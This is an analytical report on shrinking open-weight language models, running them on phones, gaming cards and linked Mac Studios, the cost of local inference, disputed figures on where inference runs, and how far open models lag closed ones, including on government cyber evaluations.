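Skill at long agent tasks also transfers poorly, probably because the teacher's transcripts contain the teacher's mistakes and not the student's. A student that makes a different mistake at step 40 has seen few examples of how to recover. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026), an account of one developer's experiments, reports large differences depending on the training transcripts and on the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. These were single runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

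### Removing experts

Expert pruning applies only to MoE models. An engineer runs the model on sample tasks, records how much each expert contributes, and deletes those that contribute least. In R1, about 654 billion of the 671 billion parameters belong to routed experts, so deleting half of these experts would reduce the 4-bit weights from 336 GB to about 172 GB. The number of active parameters stays the same, because the router still picks eight experts per token.

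Researchers at the chip company Cerebras reported in 2025 that they could remove half the experts from two very large models with almost no loss on programming and tool use. This is risky because an expert that does little for the sample tasks, such as English-language programming, may matter for tasks they leave out, such as Polish or chemistry.

Quantization has a milder form of the same problem. An early 2-bit version of NariQ that Kim tuned only on programming sessions scored 77.3% on AIME. Adding general material raised the score to 86.0%.

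### How to test a shrunk model

Anyone judging how far a model can be shrunk should start with the capability of concern. If the worry is an agent that breaks into computer networks, the test should involve many steps, real tools and long contexts. An average score over 20 benchmarks is a poor measure of that ability.

The original and shrunk models should run on the same tasks with the same harness, time limit and number of attempts. The harness alone can change a score a great deal. Qwen3.6-27B has a published score of 59.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In the distillation experiments above, a 4-bit version solved 38 tasks with a different harness, or about 43% if the run covered all 89. Because the harness also changed, it is impossible to tell from these two scores how much of the gap is due to quantization.

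When judging safety, testers should also give the shrunk model the help that a determined user would. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, a single chance to repair a malformed step raised one model's success rate from 45% to 57% at 8 bits. Varying the precision between 8 and 3 bits changed this model's success rate by less than that.

The test has to be large enough to detect a loss that matters. With 113 tasks and one attempt at each, Kim's standard errors were about 3.5 points, so a real loss of five points could easily go unnoticed. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many tasks.

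The judge should check the actual file, because a model's label can understate its average number of bits per weight. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* cites PrismML's example of an earlier Qwen model whose "2-bit" version averages 2.8 bits. In Kim's comparison, a version labelled 2.20 bits averages 2.91.

Benchmark tuning is harder to spot. A developer may accidentally train on the test questions, or on so many similar ones that the score no longer reflects general ability. The best check is to test both models on new, unpublished tasks of the same kind. If the small model's score drops much more than the large model's, tuning is the likely reason. The judge should also ask what material was used to compress the model. Kim removed every software project that appears in DeepSWE from the sessions he used for tuning, which makes his result more believable.

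The loss from shrinking a model may matter less than it seems, because a user who can recognise a correct result can make up for part of it by trying again. Kim's 2-bit version solved 29% of the DeepSWE tasks, while the original solved 39%. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, five attempts would raise these figures to 82% and 92%. In reality, some tasks are beyond both versions, so the gain would be smaller.

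### Do small models only look capable?

Sceptics argue that small models imitate the style of large ones and do well on familiar tests without having the underlying ability. The September version of Bonsai is good evidence for this view, since it kept 98% of the original model's average score but solved no tasks on DeepSWE. Small models also hold less factual knowledge than large ones, and better training won't close that gap.

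The objection that small models only imitate style doesn't hold in general. Qwen3.8-27B solved 44 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks in Kim's test and about 46 in Unsloth's, which used different agent software. A model can't pass a project's automated tests after 150 tool calls by imitating style alone. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, the same model completed 93.3% of the tasks with a median of 8 tool calls, while other models of its size needed 13 to 15.

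Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 14 GB at 4 bits, and most tests find little damage at that precision. It is doubtful whether the same holds for versions under 3 bits, or for models whose developers report only short tests.

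## Testing what desktop machines and small clusters can run

A good gaming card can hold Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits, but the best open models need 30 to 100 times as much memory. In late 2026, a few linked desktop computers can hold some of them.

### From phones to a single server

The table lists the machines from smallest to largest. The models use about 4 bits per weight, except that Muse Spark Open fits on the four Macs at 8 bits.

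| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth, per second | Price | Large model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | 12 to 16 GB | about 80 GB | about $1,000 | 4 billion parameters |
| Gaming card (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 1,790 GB | $1,999 without the computer | About 30 billion parameters |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 desktop | 128 GB | 256 GB | about $2,000 | Qwen3.5-122B |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB | $3,999 | Qwen3.5-122B |
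| Mac Studio, M5 Max | up to 128 GB | 614 GB | from $2,499 | Qwen3.5-122B |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | 1,200 GB | about $9,500 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB | $22,299 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash |
| Four linked M5 Ultras | 1,024 GB | 4,800 GB in total | about $38,000 | Muse Spark Open |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 26,800 GB in total | about $250,000 in 2025 | Muse Spark Open |
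| Server with eight B300s | 2,304 GB | 64,000 GB in total | about $32 per hour to rent | Kimi K3 |

The Mac specifications come from Digital Trends' *Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio gets a huge AI boost* (2026). The prices of the gaming card, the AMD desktop and the DGX Spark are from 2025, and many shops have charged more since.

On a phone, memory is the main limit. ApXML's *Spark X2.5 4B* estimates that this 4-billion-parameter model needs about 5.5 GB at 4 bits with a context of 8,000 tokens. The weights take up 1.9 GB of that, the KV cache 1.1 GB and the software 2.5 GB. The model accepts about a million tokens, but at 144 KB per token, a cache for that many would take up about 150 GB. Even with the short context, a phone could generate at most about 27 tokens per second, and it would slow down as it got hot. PrismML's 5.9 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B might fit on some phones, but it would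 generate no more than 14 tokens per second.

A gaming card has a quarter of the memory of the AMD desktop or the DGX Spark but reads it about seven times as fast. A 27-billion-parameter dense model at 4 bits could reach 133 tokens per second on the card and about 20 on either desktop. *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark* (Morishige, 2026) reports tests of three models of roughly this size on a single machine. Sparse models make better use of the desktops. Qwen3.5-122B uses about 10 billion parameters per token, so its ceiling on a DGX Spark is about 55 tokens per second. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as the DGX Spark.

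Prefill speed and software support matter as well as bandwidth. Tom's Hardware says in *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* (2026) that a Mac Studio with the older M4 Max chip generates text faster than the DGX Spark or the AMD desktop, but the site has generally preferred the DGX Spark's chip for its all-round performance and software support. The DGX Spark is quicker at prefill, which is why EXO Labs, the company behind the desktop demonstration described earlier, used it to read the prompt and a Mac to write the answer. According to Tom's Hardware, the DGX Spark sends the cache to the Mac one layer at a time, so that the transfer overlaps with the rest of prefill.

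The speed formula predicts differences between similar machines well. Apple's M5 chip reads memory 28% faster than the M4, and 9to5Mac's *Apple shows how much faster the M5 runs local LLMs* (2025) reports that it generated tokens 19 to 27% faster in Apple's tests. The formula is much less accurate about absolute speed. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, it gives a maximum of about 120 tokens per second at 4 bits on an M3 Ultra, which reads about 800 GB per second. In its developers' own tests, Rapid-MLX, an open-source program for running models on Macs, reached 31 to 56 tokens per second, and MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* reports about 35. A single Mac therefore seems to reach between a quarter and a half of the maximum with a sparse model.

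An eight-chip server is far faster than any of the desktops. Renting a B300 server at $4 per chip-hour costs $32 per hour, so the price of the four Macs would cover about seven weeks of continuous use. Second-hand servers with A100s, the generation before the H100, can also have 640 GB of memory. They usually cost much less than new ones, but the A100 has no circuits for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point arithmetic.

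### How linked Macs share a model

Two parts of Apple's software make linked Macs useful for large models. The first is remote direct memory access (RDMA), which moves data straight from one machine's memory to another's with little work by the operating system. Apple added RDMA over Thunderbolt 5 in macOS 26.2. Weinbach (2025) explains in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* that before this, two Macs joined by Thunderbolt communicated as if over Ethernet, with the delays that involves. The second is MLX, Apple's open-source machine-learning library, which divides the model and coordinates the machines.

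Apple's developer video *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX* describes two ways to divide a model between machines. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds some of the layers, and a token passes through the machines in turn. The machines rarely need to communicate, but a single user gets no extra speed because only one machine works at a time. In tensor parallelism, each machine holds a slice of every layer. All the machines work on the same token, then combine their partial results before moving on.

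Tensor parallelism is faster but needs links with very little delay. Suppose a model has 60 layers and needs two exchanges per layer, or 120 per token. Each exchange might carry 16 KB, which Thunderbolt 5 can move in about two microseconds, so the fixed delay before each transfer matters much more than the cable's capacity. A delay of 50 microseconds per exchange adds 6 milliseconds per token. A delay of 300 microseconds, which is plausible for ordinary networking, adds 36 milliseconds and limits the cluster to 28 tokens per second, even if the calculations take no time.

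Apple recommends a mesh, in which a cable joins every pair of machines, to keep the delay short. Four Macs need six cables in total and three ports per Mac. Eight would need 28 cables and seven ports per Mac, so larger clusters tend to need a ring, in which each machine connects only to its neighbours. The ring is slower for the small messages that dominate decode.

In Apple's demonstration, four M3 Ultras ran a 27-billion-parameter model almost three times as fast as one. The same cluster ran Kimi K2.6, whose trillion parameters take up about a terabyte at 8 bits, too much for any single Mac. Apple (2026) claims a similar speedup of up to three times for four of the new Mac Studios.

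### Muse Spark Open at 36 tokens per second

Meta worked with Apple on software to run Muse Spark Open on Macs for the model's release on 15 October 2026. The model uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters per token. Engadget reports that Meta recommends running it on two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each, though four with 256 GB each also work.

Apple published a technical article about running models on several Macs at once. According to *Apple und Meta machen gemeinsame Sache*, a German news article, Apple reports more than 36 tokens per second on four Mac Studios. The German article doesn't give the model, precision or prompt length. The next table shows whether that speed is plausible for Muse Spark Open on four M5 Ultras.

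| Bits per weight | Weight memory | Read per token | Ceiling, four Macs | 36 tokens per second as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 408 GB | 21 GB | 229 tokens per second | 16% |
| 8 | 816 GB | 42 GB | 114 tokens per second | 31% |

A single Mac reaches a quarter to a half of its ceiling with a sparse model, and four Macs are about three times as fast as one. Together, these losses suggest that the cluster should reach 19 to 35% of its ceiling. The reported 36 tokens per second is in this range if the model runs at 8 bits, and Meta's statement that the model needs two 512 GB machines also suggests 8 bits. The reported speed is therefore believable, though it may apply only to short prompts.

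The same figures give a rough estimate for two machines. At 36 tokens per second, each token takes about 28 milliseconds, and four Macs need only 9 of those to read the 8-bit weights. The other 19 presumably go to calculations, exchanges between machines and software delays. Two Macs would need 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights. If the other 19 milliseconds stayed the same, they would generate about 27 tokens per second.

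One Mac with 512 GB of memory might be enough. At 4 bits, the weights would take up 408 GB by the formula, or about 450 GB with the usual 10% added, which leaves some room for the cache. Someone would still have to test the 4-bit version on long tasks.

In Meta's own tests, the model completed coding and video-editing tasks on the Macs. Digital Trends reports that the model fixed bugs, added features and handled the full build of Ice Cubes, an open-source app for the social network Mastodon. It also operated the video editor DaVinci Resolve, searching footage frame by frame and cropping the best shots for vertical screens. The published accounts don't give task times or failure rates.

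They also leave out the wait before the first token. With the prefill formula and the desktop speed assumed earlier (50 trillion operations per second), processing 142,000 new tokens would take about four minutes on one Mac and at least one minute on four. The M5 Ultra may be faster than assumed, since Apple claims it has up to 4.3 times the AI computing power of the M3 Ultra.

Desktop clusters also fall short on reliability. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* reports that the hardware reviewer Jeff Geerling ran into stability problems over Thunderbolt and other bugs when he tested an M3 Ultra cluster on early software. Apple has had time to fix these since, but an agent that works all night needs every machine and cable to keep working.

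Larger models need more Macs. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 TB, so it needs four 512 GB machines, which cost about $89,000. The machines must read about 137 GB per token, which limits them to 35 tokens per second. With the same losses, the real speed would be about 7 to 12 tokens per second.

### What a local token costs

The simplest estimate assumes that the four Macs last three years and write for one user without pause:

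*cost per million output tokens = price × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × seconds of use)*

Running nonstop for three years at 36 tokens per second, the Macs would generate about 3.4 billion tokens, so the $38,000 price comes to $11.16 per million tokens. If they draw 800 watts in total and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds about 93 cents per million.

The recommended pair of 512 GB machines is a worse buy than four smaller machines, which have the same total memory but twice the bandwidth. The pair costs about $44,600, and at the estimated 27 tokens per second, each million tokens would cost about $17.

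No desktop is busy all the time, and idle hours raise the cost in proportion. Batching, which means processing several requests together, lowers the cost. iClarified's *Apple Shows How to Run AI Agents Locally on Mac With MLX* describes how MLX can batch requests from parallel subagents. Even one person can therefore sometimes fill part of a batch. In a test of smaller models on a single Mac, 16 simultaneous requests raised total output by up to 4.3 times. The table applies that gain to the four-Mac cluster and leaves out electricity.

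| Hours of use per day | One request at a time | Sixteen requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | $11 | $2.60 |
| 8 | $33 | $7.80 |
| 1 | $268 | $62 |

The right-hand column is probably optimistic for Muse Spark Open, because small batches help MoE models less. Each user would also get only about 10 tokens per second. On the other hand, if the owner sold the machines for half their price after three years, every figure in the table would halve.

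Meta's price for Muse Spark 1.2, a closed model in the same family, is a rough guide to what a provider would charge for Muse Spark Open. Enterprise DNA's *Muse Spark 1.2* lists $4.25 per million output tokens, $1.25 per million input tokens and $0.15 per million cached input tokens. For short prompts, the Macs therefore cost more than twice as much as the hosted model even if they run continuously, and about eight times as much if they run eight hours a day.

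Long agent sessions change the comparison, because customers using a hosted model pay for the cached context again at every step. SemiAnalysis's median coding-agent request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. If all but 1,600 of the input tokens are cached, the request costs 2.5 cents at Meta's prices: 2.1 cents for the cached input, 0.2 cents for the new input and 0.2 cents for the output.

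On the Macs, the same request takes about 1 second of prefill and 12 seconds of decode, followed by a pause of about 4 seconds while the agent uses a tool. At 0.04 cents per second, these 17 seconds cost about 0.7 cents. The Macs are then cheaper than the hosted model if they are used for more than about seven hours a day. Long contexts would slow decode somewhat, so the Macs would need more hours of use per day to be cheaper.

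This compares an owner's cost with a seller's price. A provider's cost for cached tokens is probably much lower than what it charges, so competition could lower prices enough to remove the local advantage. Meta's price may not reflect its costs either. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article about an earlier version of the model, points out that Meta can subsidize its AI services with advertising revenue.

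The hosted model is also likely to be faster. A single B300 server ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has slightly more active parameters than Muse Spark Open, at 187 tokens per second for one user, about five times the Macs' speed. Many buyers would choose the Macs for privacy or independence rather than to save money, but Meta's licence limits commercial use.

### How the memory shortage raised the entry price

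Memory became much more expensive in 2026, largely because chipmakers shifted production towards AI data centres. Apple's prices show the effect on local AI. In March 2025, upgrading a Mac Studio from 96 GB to 512 GB cost $4,000, or $9.62 per gigabyte. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026) lists the same upgrade on the M5 Ultra at $15,500, or $37.26 per gigabyte. The upgrade now makes up 70% of the price of the cheapest 512 GB machine.

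Apple sold no large-memory Macs for part of 2026. It stopped selling the 512 GB version of the M3 Ultra in March and the 256 GB version by May, leaving only the 96 GB version. The 512 GB option returned in the autumn, with delivery between late November and early December.

In 2025, the cheapest way to get a terabyte of memory in Mac Studios was to buy two 512 GB machines for about $19,000. A terabyte in Mac Studios now costs about $38,000, so the minimum hardware for a model like Muse Spark Open has doubled in price.

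The hardware cost per generated token has risen much less than the price of the machines. Four 256 GB M3 Ultras cost about $22,400 in 2025, and four such machines now cost 70% more. But the M5 Ultra reads memory 50% faster, so by the speed formula each token costs only about 13% more. The shortage has mainly hurt people who want to run a large model occasionally, since they need all the memory but spread its cost over few tokens.

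### Keeping the experts in ordinary memory

A cheaper way to run a large MoE model is to put only part of it in fast memory. The graphics card holds the KV cache and the weights that the model uses for every token, while the routed experts stay in the computer's ordinary memory. The main processor does the selected experts' calculations and sends the small result back to the card.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, reads 38 GB per token, of which about 27 GB are weights that every token uses and 11 GB are routed experts. The 27 GB barely fit on an RTX 5090, which can read them in 15 milliseconds. A server board with twelve memory channels might read 500 GB per second from ordinary memory, so the experts would take another 22 milliseconds. One gaming card and about 840 GB of ordinary memory could therefore generate at most about 27 tokens per second.

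The processor has to run the experts where they are stored because copying them to the card would take too long. The link between the card and the rest of the computer carries about 64 GB per second, so copying 11 GB would take 172 milliseconds for every token. Reading the experts from a disk at 10 GB per second would be slower still, at about one token per second.

The method works much less well for long prompts and large batches. A long prompt uses nearly all the experts, and the main processor does the arithmetic far more slowly than a graphics card. With many requests at once, the machine has to read most of the 840 GB at each step, which takes more than a second. The method therefore suits a single user who is willing to wait, and it saves less money now that ordinary memory is also expensive.

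### Splitting a model across the internet

People who can't afford the memory could pool machines they already own. Petals, a research project from 2022, let volunteers do this over the internet. Each volunteer's graphics card held a few layers of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and the cards passed each token along in turn. The developers reported about one token per second.

Faster cards wouldn't help much, because most of the time is spent sending data between homes. Fifteen gaming cards have 480 GB of memory, enough for Muse Spark Open at 4 bits. If each hop takes 50 milliseconds, a token takes 0.75 seconds to pass through all fifteen, which limits the network to 1.3 tokens per second for each user. Tensor parallelism would be far slower, because its 120 exchanges per token would take at least 6 seconds over the same connections, compared with a few milliseconds over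 Thunderbolt.

Long prompts add another delay. At 16 KB per token, each volunteer has to pass on about 2.3 GB for a prompt of 142,000 tokens, which takes about three minutes on a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second.

Speculative decoding can recover some of the lost speed by producing several tokens per trip through the network, and the cards can work on other users' requests while one user's token is travelling. Fifty users might each get about one token per second, so the network's total output could exceed that of the four Macs. But every request depends on all fifteen volunteers staying online, unless others hold copies of the same layers. Petals is also a poor choice for anything confidential, because volunteers handle data derived from other people's prompts.

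## Reading the figures on where inference runs now

Desktop machines can run strong open models, but few published figures show how much of the world's inference happens on them. Most available figures measure something else, such as chip sales, downloads or questions that a small model could answer. The choice of unit can completely change the answer, as an imaginary working day shows.

Suppose an employee sends 90 questions to an 8-billion-parameter model on her laptop. Each uses 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens. Her coding agent also sends 10 requests to DeepSeek V4 Pro at a hosting company. Each of these is the size of SemiAnalysis's median agent request, which has 142,000 input tokens, all but 1,600 of them already cached.

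| What we count | Laptop | Hosting company | Laptop's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Output tokens | 45,000 | 4,440 | 91% |
| All tokens, including cached input | 90,000 | 1,424,440 | 6% |
| Operations (two per active parameter for each new token) | 1.4 quadrillion | 2.0 quadrillion | 42% |

A survey of users would count her once on each side. A chip analyst might count the sale of her laptop's processor as "edge" revenue (revenue from outside the large data centres), even if she never ran a model on it. No company or agency appears to publish a worldwide count of tokens by location, so people who argue about centralization use other measures.

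### Three-quarters of chip revenue

Neel Khokhani, chief executive of Epochal Corporation, claims in *Why is the AI industry still talking as if everything belongs in the cloud?* that edge processing accounted for more than 75% of AI chip revenue in 2025. He names no source for the figure, and he counts phones, factory equipment and servers in office cupboards as "edge".

The claim conflicts with the same article's figure of $26 billion for the edge AI hardware market in 2025. If that was over 75% of the total, sales of all AI chips came to less than $35 billion. Fortune Business Insights' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chipsets Market Size, Share & Industry Analysis* values the whole market at $96 billion for that year, which would make the edge share 27%. Even $96 billion looks too low, because Nvidia alone reported about $115 billion of data-centre revenue, including networking equipment,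 for the year to January 2025. If the total were only that revenue plus the $26 billion of edge hardware, the edge share would be 18%.

Other market researchers give much smaller amounts for the edge. TimesTech's *Edge AI Chips Market to Surpass $36.1B by 2034* cites an estimate of $8.3 billion for 2025, and Global Market Insights puts chips for AI on devices at $1.8 billion in 2024.

These estimates probably differ so much because the researchers count different chips. ABI Research's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a set of market data, covers cars, wearables, smart homes and tiny sensors. Fortune Business Insights also assigns the largest share of its market to the edge and names consumer electronics as the largest group of buyers. Nearly every new phone processor has some circuits for AI. If an analyst counts the full price of each processor, assumed to be $50, a billion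 phones add $50 billion to edge revenue.

Little of that revenue relates to frontier models. Phones can hold only small language models, and a car's chip mostly interprets camera images. Revenue also doesn't measure how much people use a chip. Someone who uses AI on a phone for ten minutes a day leaves the phone's AI circuits idle more than 99% of the time, while a hosting company tries to keep its chips busy around the clock.

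### Computing capacity

People often cite the growth of inference as evidence that AI is spreading out. Khokhani says inference makes up two-thirds of AI computing, up from one-third in 2023. Knight (2026), in *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*, quotes the same two-thirds from the head of sales at Positron, a maker of inference servers, but gives the 2023 share as 15%. At least one of the 2023 figures must be wrong, unless they measure different things.

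Neither figure bears on location. A gigawatt campus can spend two-thirds of its computing on inference as easily as a small site can.

Ownership is different from location too, because a company that owns a large share of the world's AI chips may spread them over dozens of sites. Ownership totals also normally include chips used for training. Khokhani reports that Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders it could not fill because it lacked power and finished buildings, which is some evidence of demand for the largest owners' capacity. He treats this as a reason to build smaller sites, but it also means that customers were waiting for a centralized service.

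In December 2025, Shayle Kann, who hosts the Latitude Media podcast, put the share of AI computing in large data centres at "effectively 100%". His figure covers training as well as inference, and nearly all training happens at large sites, so the share for inference alone could be lower. For example, it would be 94% if training made up half of all AI computing and the true overall share were 97%.

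Kann's "effectively 100%" is hard to accept literally, because later in the conversation he set the boundary between large and edge data centres at 100 megawatts. His guest, Ben Lee, had studied 15 of Meta's data centres from before the boom in generative AI, and each used between 15 and 50 megawatts. Any AI chips in buildings of that size would count as edge computing by Kann's definition. His figure is more believable if it means that almost all AI computing happens in data centres of some kind.

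### Why Lee expects 80% to move

Lee guessed that 80% of inference could leave the largest sites by 2035. He based this on a pattern he says is common in computing, in which a few popular tasks account for most of the work. Nearby data centres could handle those tasks, which might include sorting email and analysing photos, while the largest sites kept the rare and difficult requests. The pattern is a rule of thumb, and Lee offered no measurements of AI use to support it.

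Lee also expects electricity to push operators towards smaller sites, because few places can supply a gigawatt and ten sites of 100 megawatts may eventually be easier to find. Khokhani says large new projects in Northern Virginia may have to wait up to seven years for a grid connection, which supports Lee's point.

His other reason is delay. Robots and self-driving cars have to react quickly, so some of their computing must be close by. Distance matters much less for chat. A 500-token answer at 50 tokens per second takes 10 seconds, and moving the server closer might save a tenth of a second. Lee himself observed that people have become used to waiting because of chatbots.

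Lee compared the future network to the local data centres that already store copies of popular web pages. An operator can likewise copy a model's weights to many cities. But serving a stored page takes almost no computation, whereas a model has to compute every new answer. Each city would therefore need enough chips for its own busiest hour, although nearby cities could handle some of the overflow.

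The forecast depends on what happens to the large sites. Lee said that if demand for training levels off, their owners will have spare chips and use them for inference, which would make it hard to justify building more data centres near users. He thought smaller sites would gain if AI companies began to compete on speed. But many existing city data centres would need new power and cooling equipment before they could hold AI chips.

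Software agents could further weaken the case for running models near users. Lee expects agents to generate most inference requests, because typing speed limits how many requests people can make. An agent that already runs in a large data centre gains nothing from a model closer to its human owner.

Lee expects only about 1% of inference to run on consumer devices because phones have limited memory, small batteries and little ability to shed heat. He assumed that phones would run a model of about 7 billion parameters, which would do well only on a limited set of tasks. Laptops and desktops have advanced a good deal since his estimate, so 1% may be too low. The smaller data centres that gain most of the work could still have the same owners as the large ones.

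### Who gains from the forecasts

Many of the people who publish these figures would profit if others believed them. Positron told Knight that modular data centres suit its low-power servers, and Oracle is installing about 340 of those servers in its own cloud. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, points out that Intel has a clear commercial reason to promote inference on PCs. He says Intel's technical claims should be weighed with its incentives in mind, though those incentives don't make it wrong.

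Kann invests in energy start-ups and used the episode to invite founders working on edge AI to contact him. Lee is a visiting researcher at Google, which runs some of the world's largest data centres. Cloud companies' interest is the opposite of Intel's, because they need investors and electricity suppliers to believe that demand will fill their data centres.

Forecasts also differ in what they count, in ways that favour the seller. Khokhani cites two predictions from the research firm IDC. The first is that 80% of chief information officers will turn to edge services for AI inference by 2027, a share that would include an officer who moves a single camera system to the edge. The second is that half of *enterprise* inference will run on devices or edge nodes by 2030, a figure that excludes the public's use of chatbots.

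### The 88.7% of queries

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) reports that small local models can answer 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries (one question and one answer). The figure measures what these models could do and doesn't show where people's questions go today.

The team used about a million queries. Half came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT prompts, and nearly all the rest from NaturalReasoning, a set of questions mainly about science, mathematics and computing. Another 38,500 were exam questions from two benchmarks, MMLU Pro and SuperGPQA. They removed chat prompts that were not in English and prompts longer than 32,000 characters, so the long inputs typical of coding agents are missing.

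The team tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, falls within that limit even though it has 120 billion parameters in total. Running it requires something like a Mac with 128 GB of memory, which few people own.

The reasoning and exam questions have reference answers. For the chat prompts, a language model compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open model, and the team counted a win or a tie as a success. By this measure, GPT-OSS-120B scored 89.2% and GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 81.9%. The test is probably a poor guide to how capable the models are, since it ranks GPT-OSS-120B above GPT-5.

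The headline figure also counts a query as a success if any local model answers it well, but a user has to pick a model before knowing which one will be right. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 71.4%. Taking the best of many answers can raise a score a lot. MMLU Pro offers ten options per question, so if 20 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% of the time. The effect in the study is smaller because real models do far better than guessing and often make the same mistakes.

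Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge this effect and use it to explain why the local models as a group beat three frontier models on three of the four query sets. In a separate simulation with only four small models, they estimate that local models can answer 80.7% of queries.

That is still a large share, and newer small models would probably do better. Many people with a good desktop computer could do without a frontier model for ordinary questions. Two members of the team work at Together AI, which sells hosted access to open models and so has no obvious interest in exaggerating what people can do at home.

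The finding is weak evidence about long agent tasks, because nearly half of the chat prompts concern arts, entertainment and media, and none requires the model to act on the result of an earlier step. If a model got 88.7% of steps right and could not repair its mistakes, it would finish a ten-step task about 30% of the time. PrismML's September model did well on short tests but failed every DeepSWE task.

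The team ran a small agent test with 245 tasks. MiniMax-M2.5, an open model, completed 37.5% of the command-line tasks on a Mac and 39.7% on a server with eight H100s, and it took about 11 times as long on the Mac. Because the same model ran on both machines, the test measures the effect of compressing it and using slower hardware. It doesn't show how local models compare with the best closed models, which were not tested.

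The study's energy results also need careful reading. In a simulation, sending suitable queries to small models on Macs and the rest to Qwen3-235B in a data centre cut energy use by 64%, even when the system sometimes chose the wrong model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the saving mainly to the smaller models, but a hosting company could run the same models in large batches. In the study's measurements, GPT-OSS-120B gave about 30 times as many correct answers per joule on a B200 handling 64 requests at once as on a Mac handling one.

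### Open weights on rented machines

A model that anyone can download may still run mostly in data centres. *Economies of Open Intelligence* analyses 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, but warns that downloads do not measure how much people use a model. Hugging Face counts at most one download per user per model per day, whether the user is a hobbyist or a hosting company. If a thousand hobbyists each ask a model ten questions a day and one company uses it to answer a million, the hobbyists account for 99.9% of the downloads and 1% of the answers.

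The data contain evidence of local use. The group lmstudio-community, which prepares files for a desktop program that runs models, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of recent models in the last year covered. Another group, which converts models for Macs, accounted for 2.6%. Some other downloads come from automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model, so they don't reflect real use.

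Figures from hosting services have the opposite bias. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosting companies, publishes rankings of the models its customers use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* cautions that OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users, and that its figures favour models without a hosted service elsewhere. OpenRouter's rankings also leave out anyone who runs a model at home, so they can't show how use of an open model is split between homes and data centres.

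Prices give a better idea of why people rent even small models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list OpenRouter's August 2025 price for Qwen3-8B as about 14 cents per million output tokens. At 4 bits, the model takes up about 4 GB and runs on an ordinary laptop. The Mac in their study reads memory at 546 GB per second, so it could generate at most about 136 tokens per second, and it drew about 240 watts when running a similar model. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, generating a million tokens would use about 7 cents of electricity at that speed and 15 cents at half of it. Electricity alone could cost the owner as much as the hosted service charges.

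## Estimating how soon a capability leaves large facilities

Where a capability runs today is weak evidence of where it could run in three years. The delay before a capability leaves large facilities has two parts. The first, the open-weight lag, is the time from a closed frontier model's release until an open-weight model of any size matches it. The second, the shrinking time, is the time from then until a model with the same capability fits on hardware of a given price.

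Anyone who can rent an eight-chip server can run a model the size of Kimi K3 as soon as the open-weight lag ends. The time it takes to fit the same capability into a smaller model matters to people who have only a desktop or a gaming card.

### The open-weight lag

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measures the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which publishes the index, for January 2023 to October 2025. Open models trailed by 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

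"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When they instead required the open model to have a higher score, the lag grew to six months.

The estimated lag for DeepSeek-R1 depends heavily on the definition. Epoch's data give R1 a score of 139.9, OpenAI's o1 142.8 and the earlier o1-preview 136.0. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, about seven weeks after o1 raised the frontier above R1's score, so the lag is seven weeks under the strict rule. The uncertainty ranges of R1 and o1 overlap widely, so there might be no lag under the lenient rule. The lag is four months if counted from the release of o1-preview, which R1 outscored.

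The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, measures an open model's lag from the release of the closed model it matches. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares two Chinese open models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, each model had five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

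AISI also used "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

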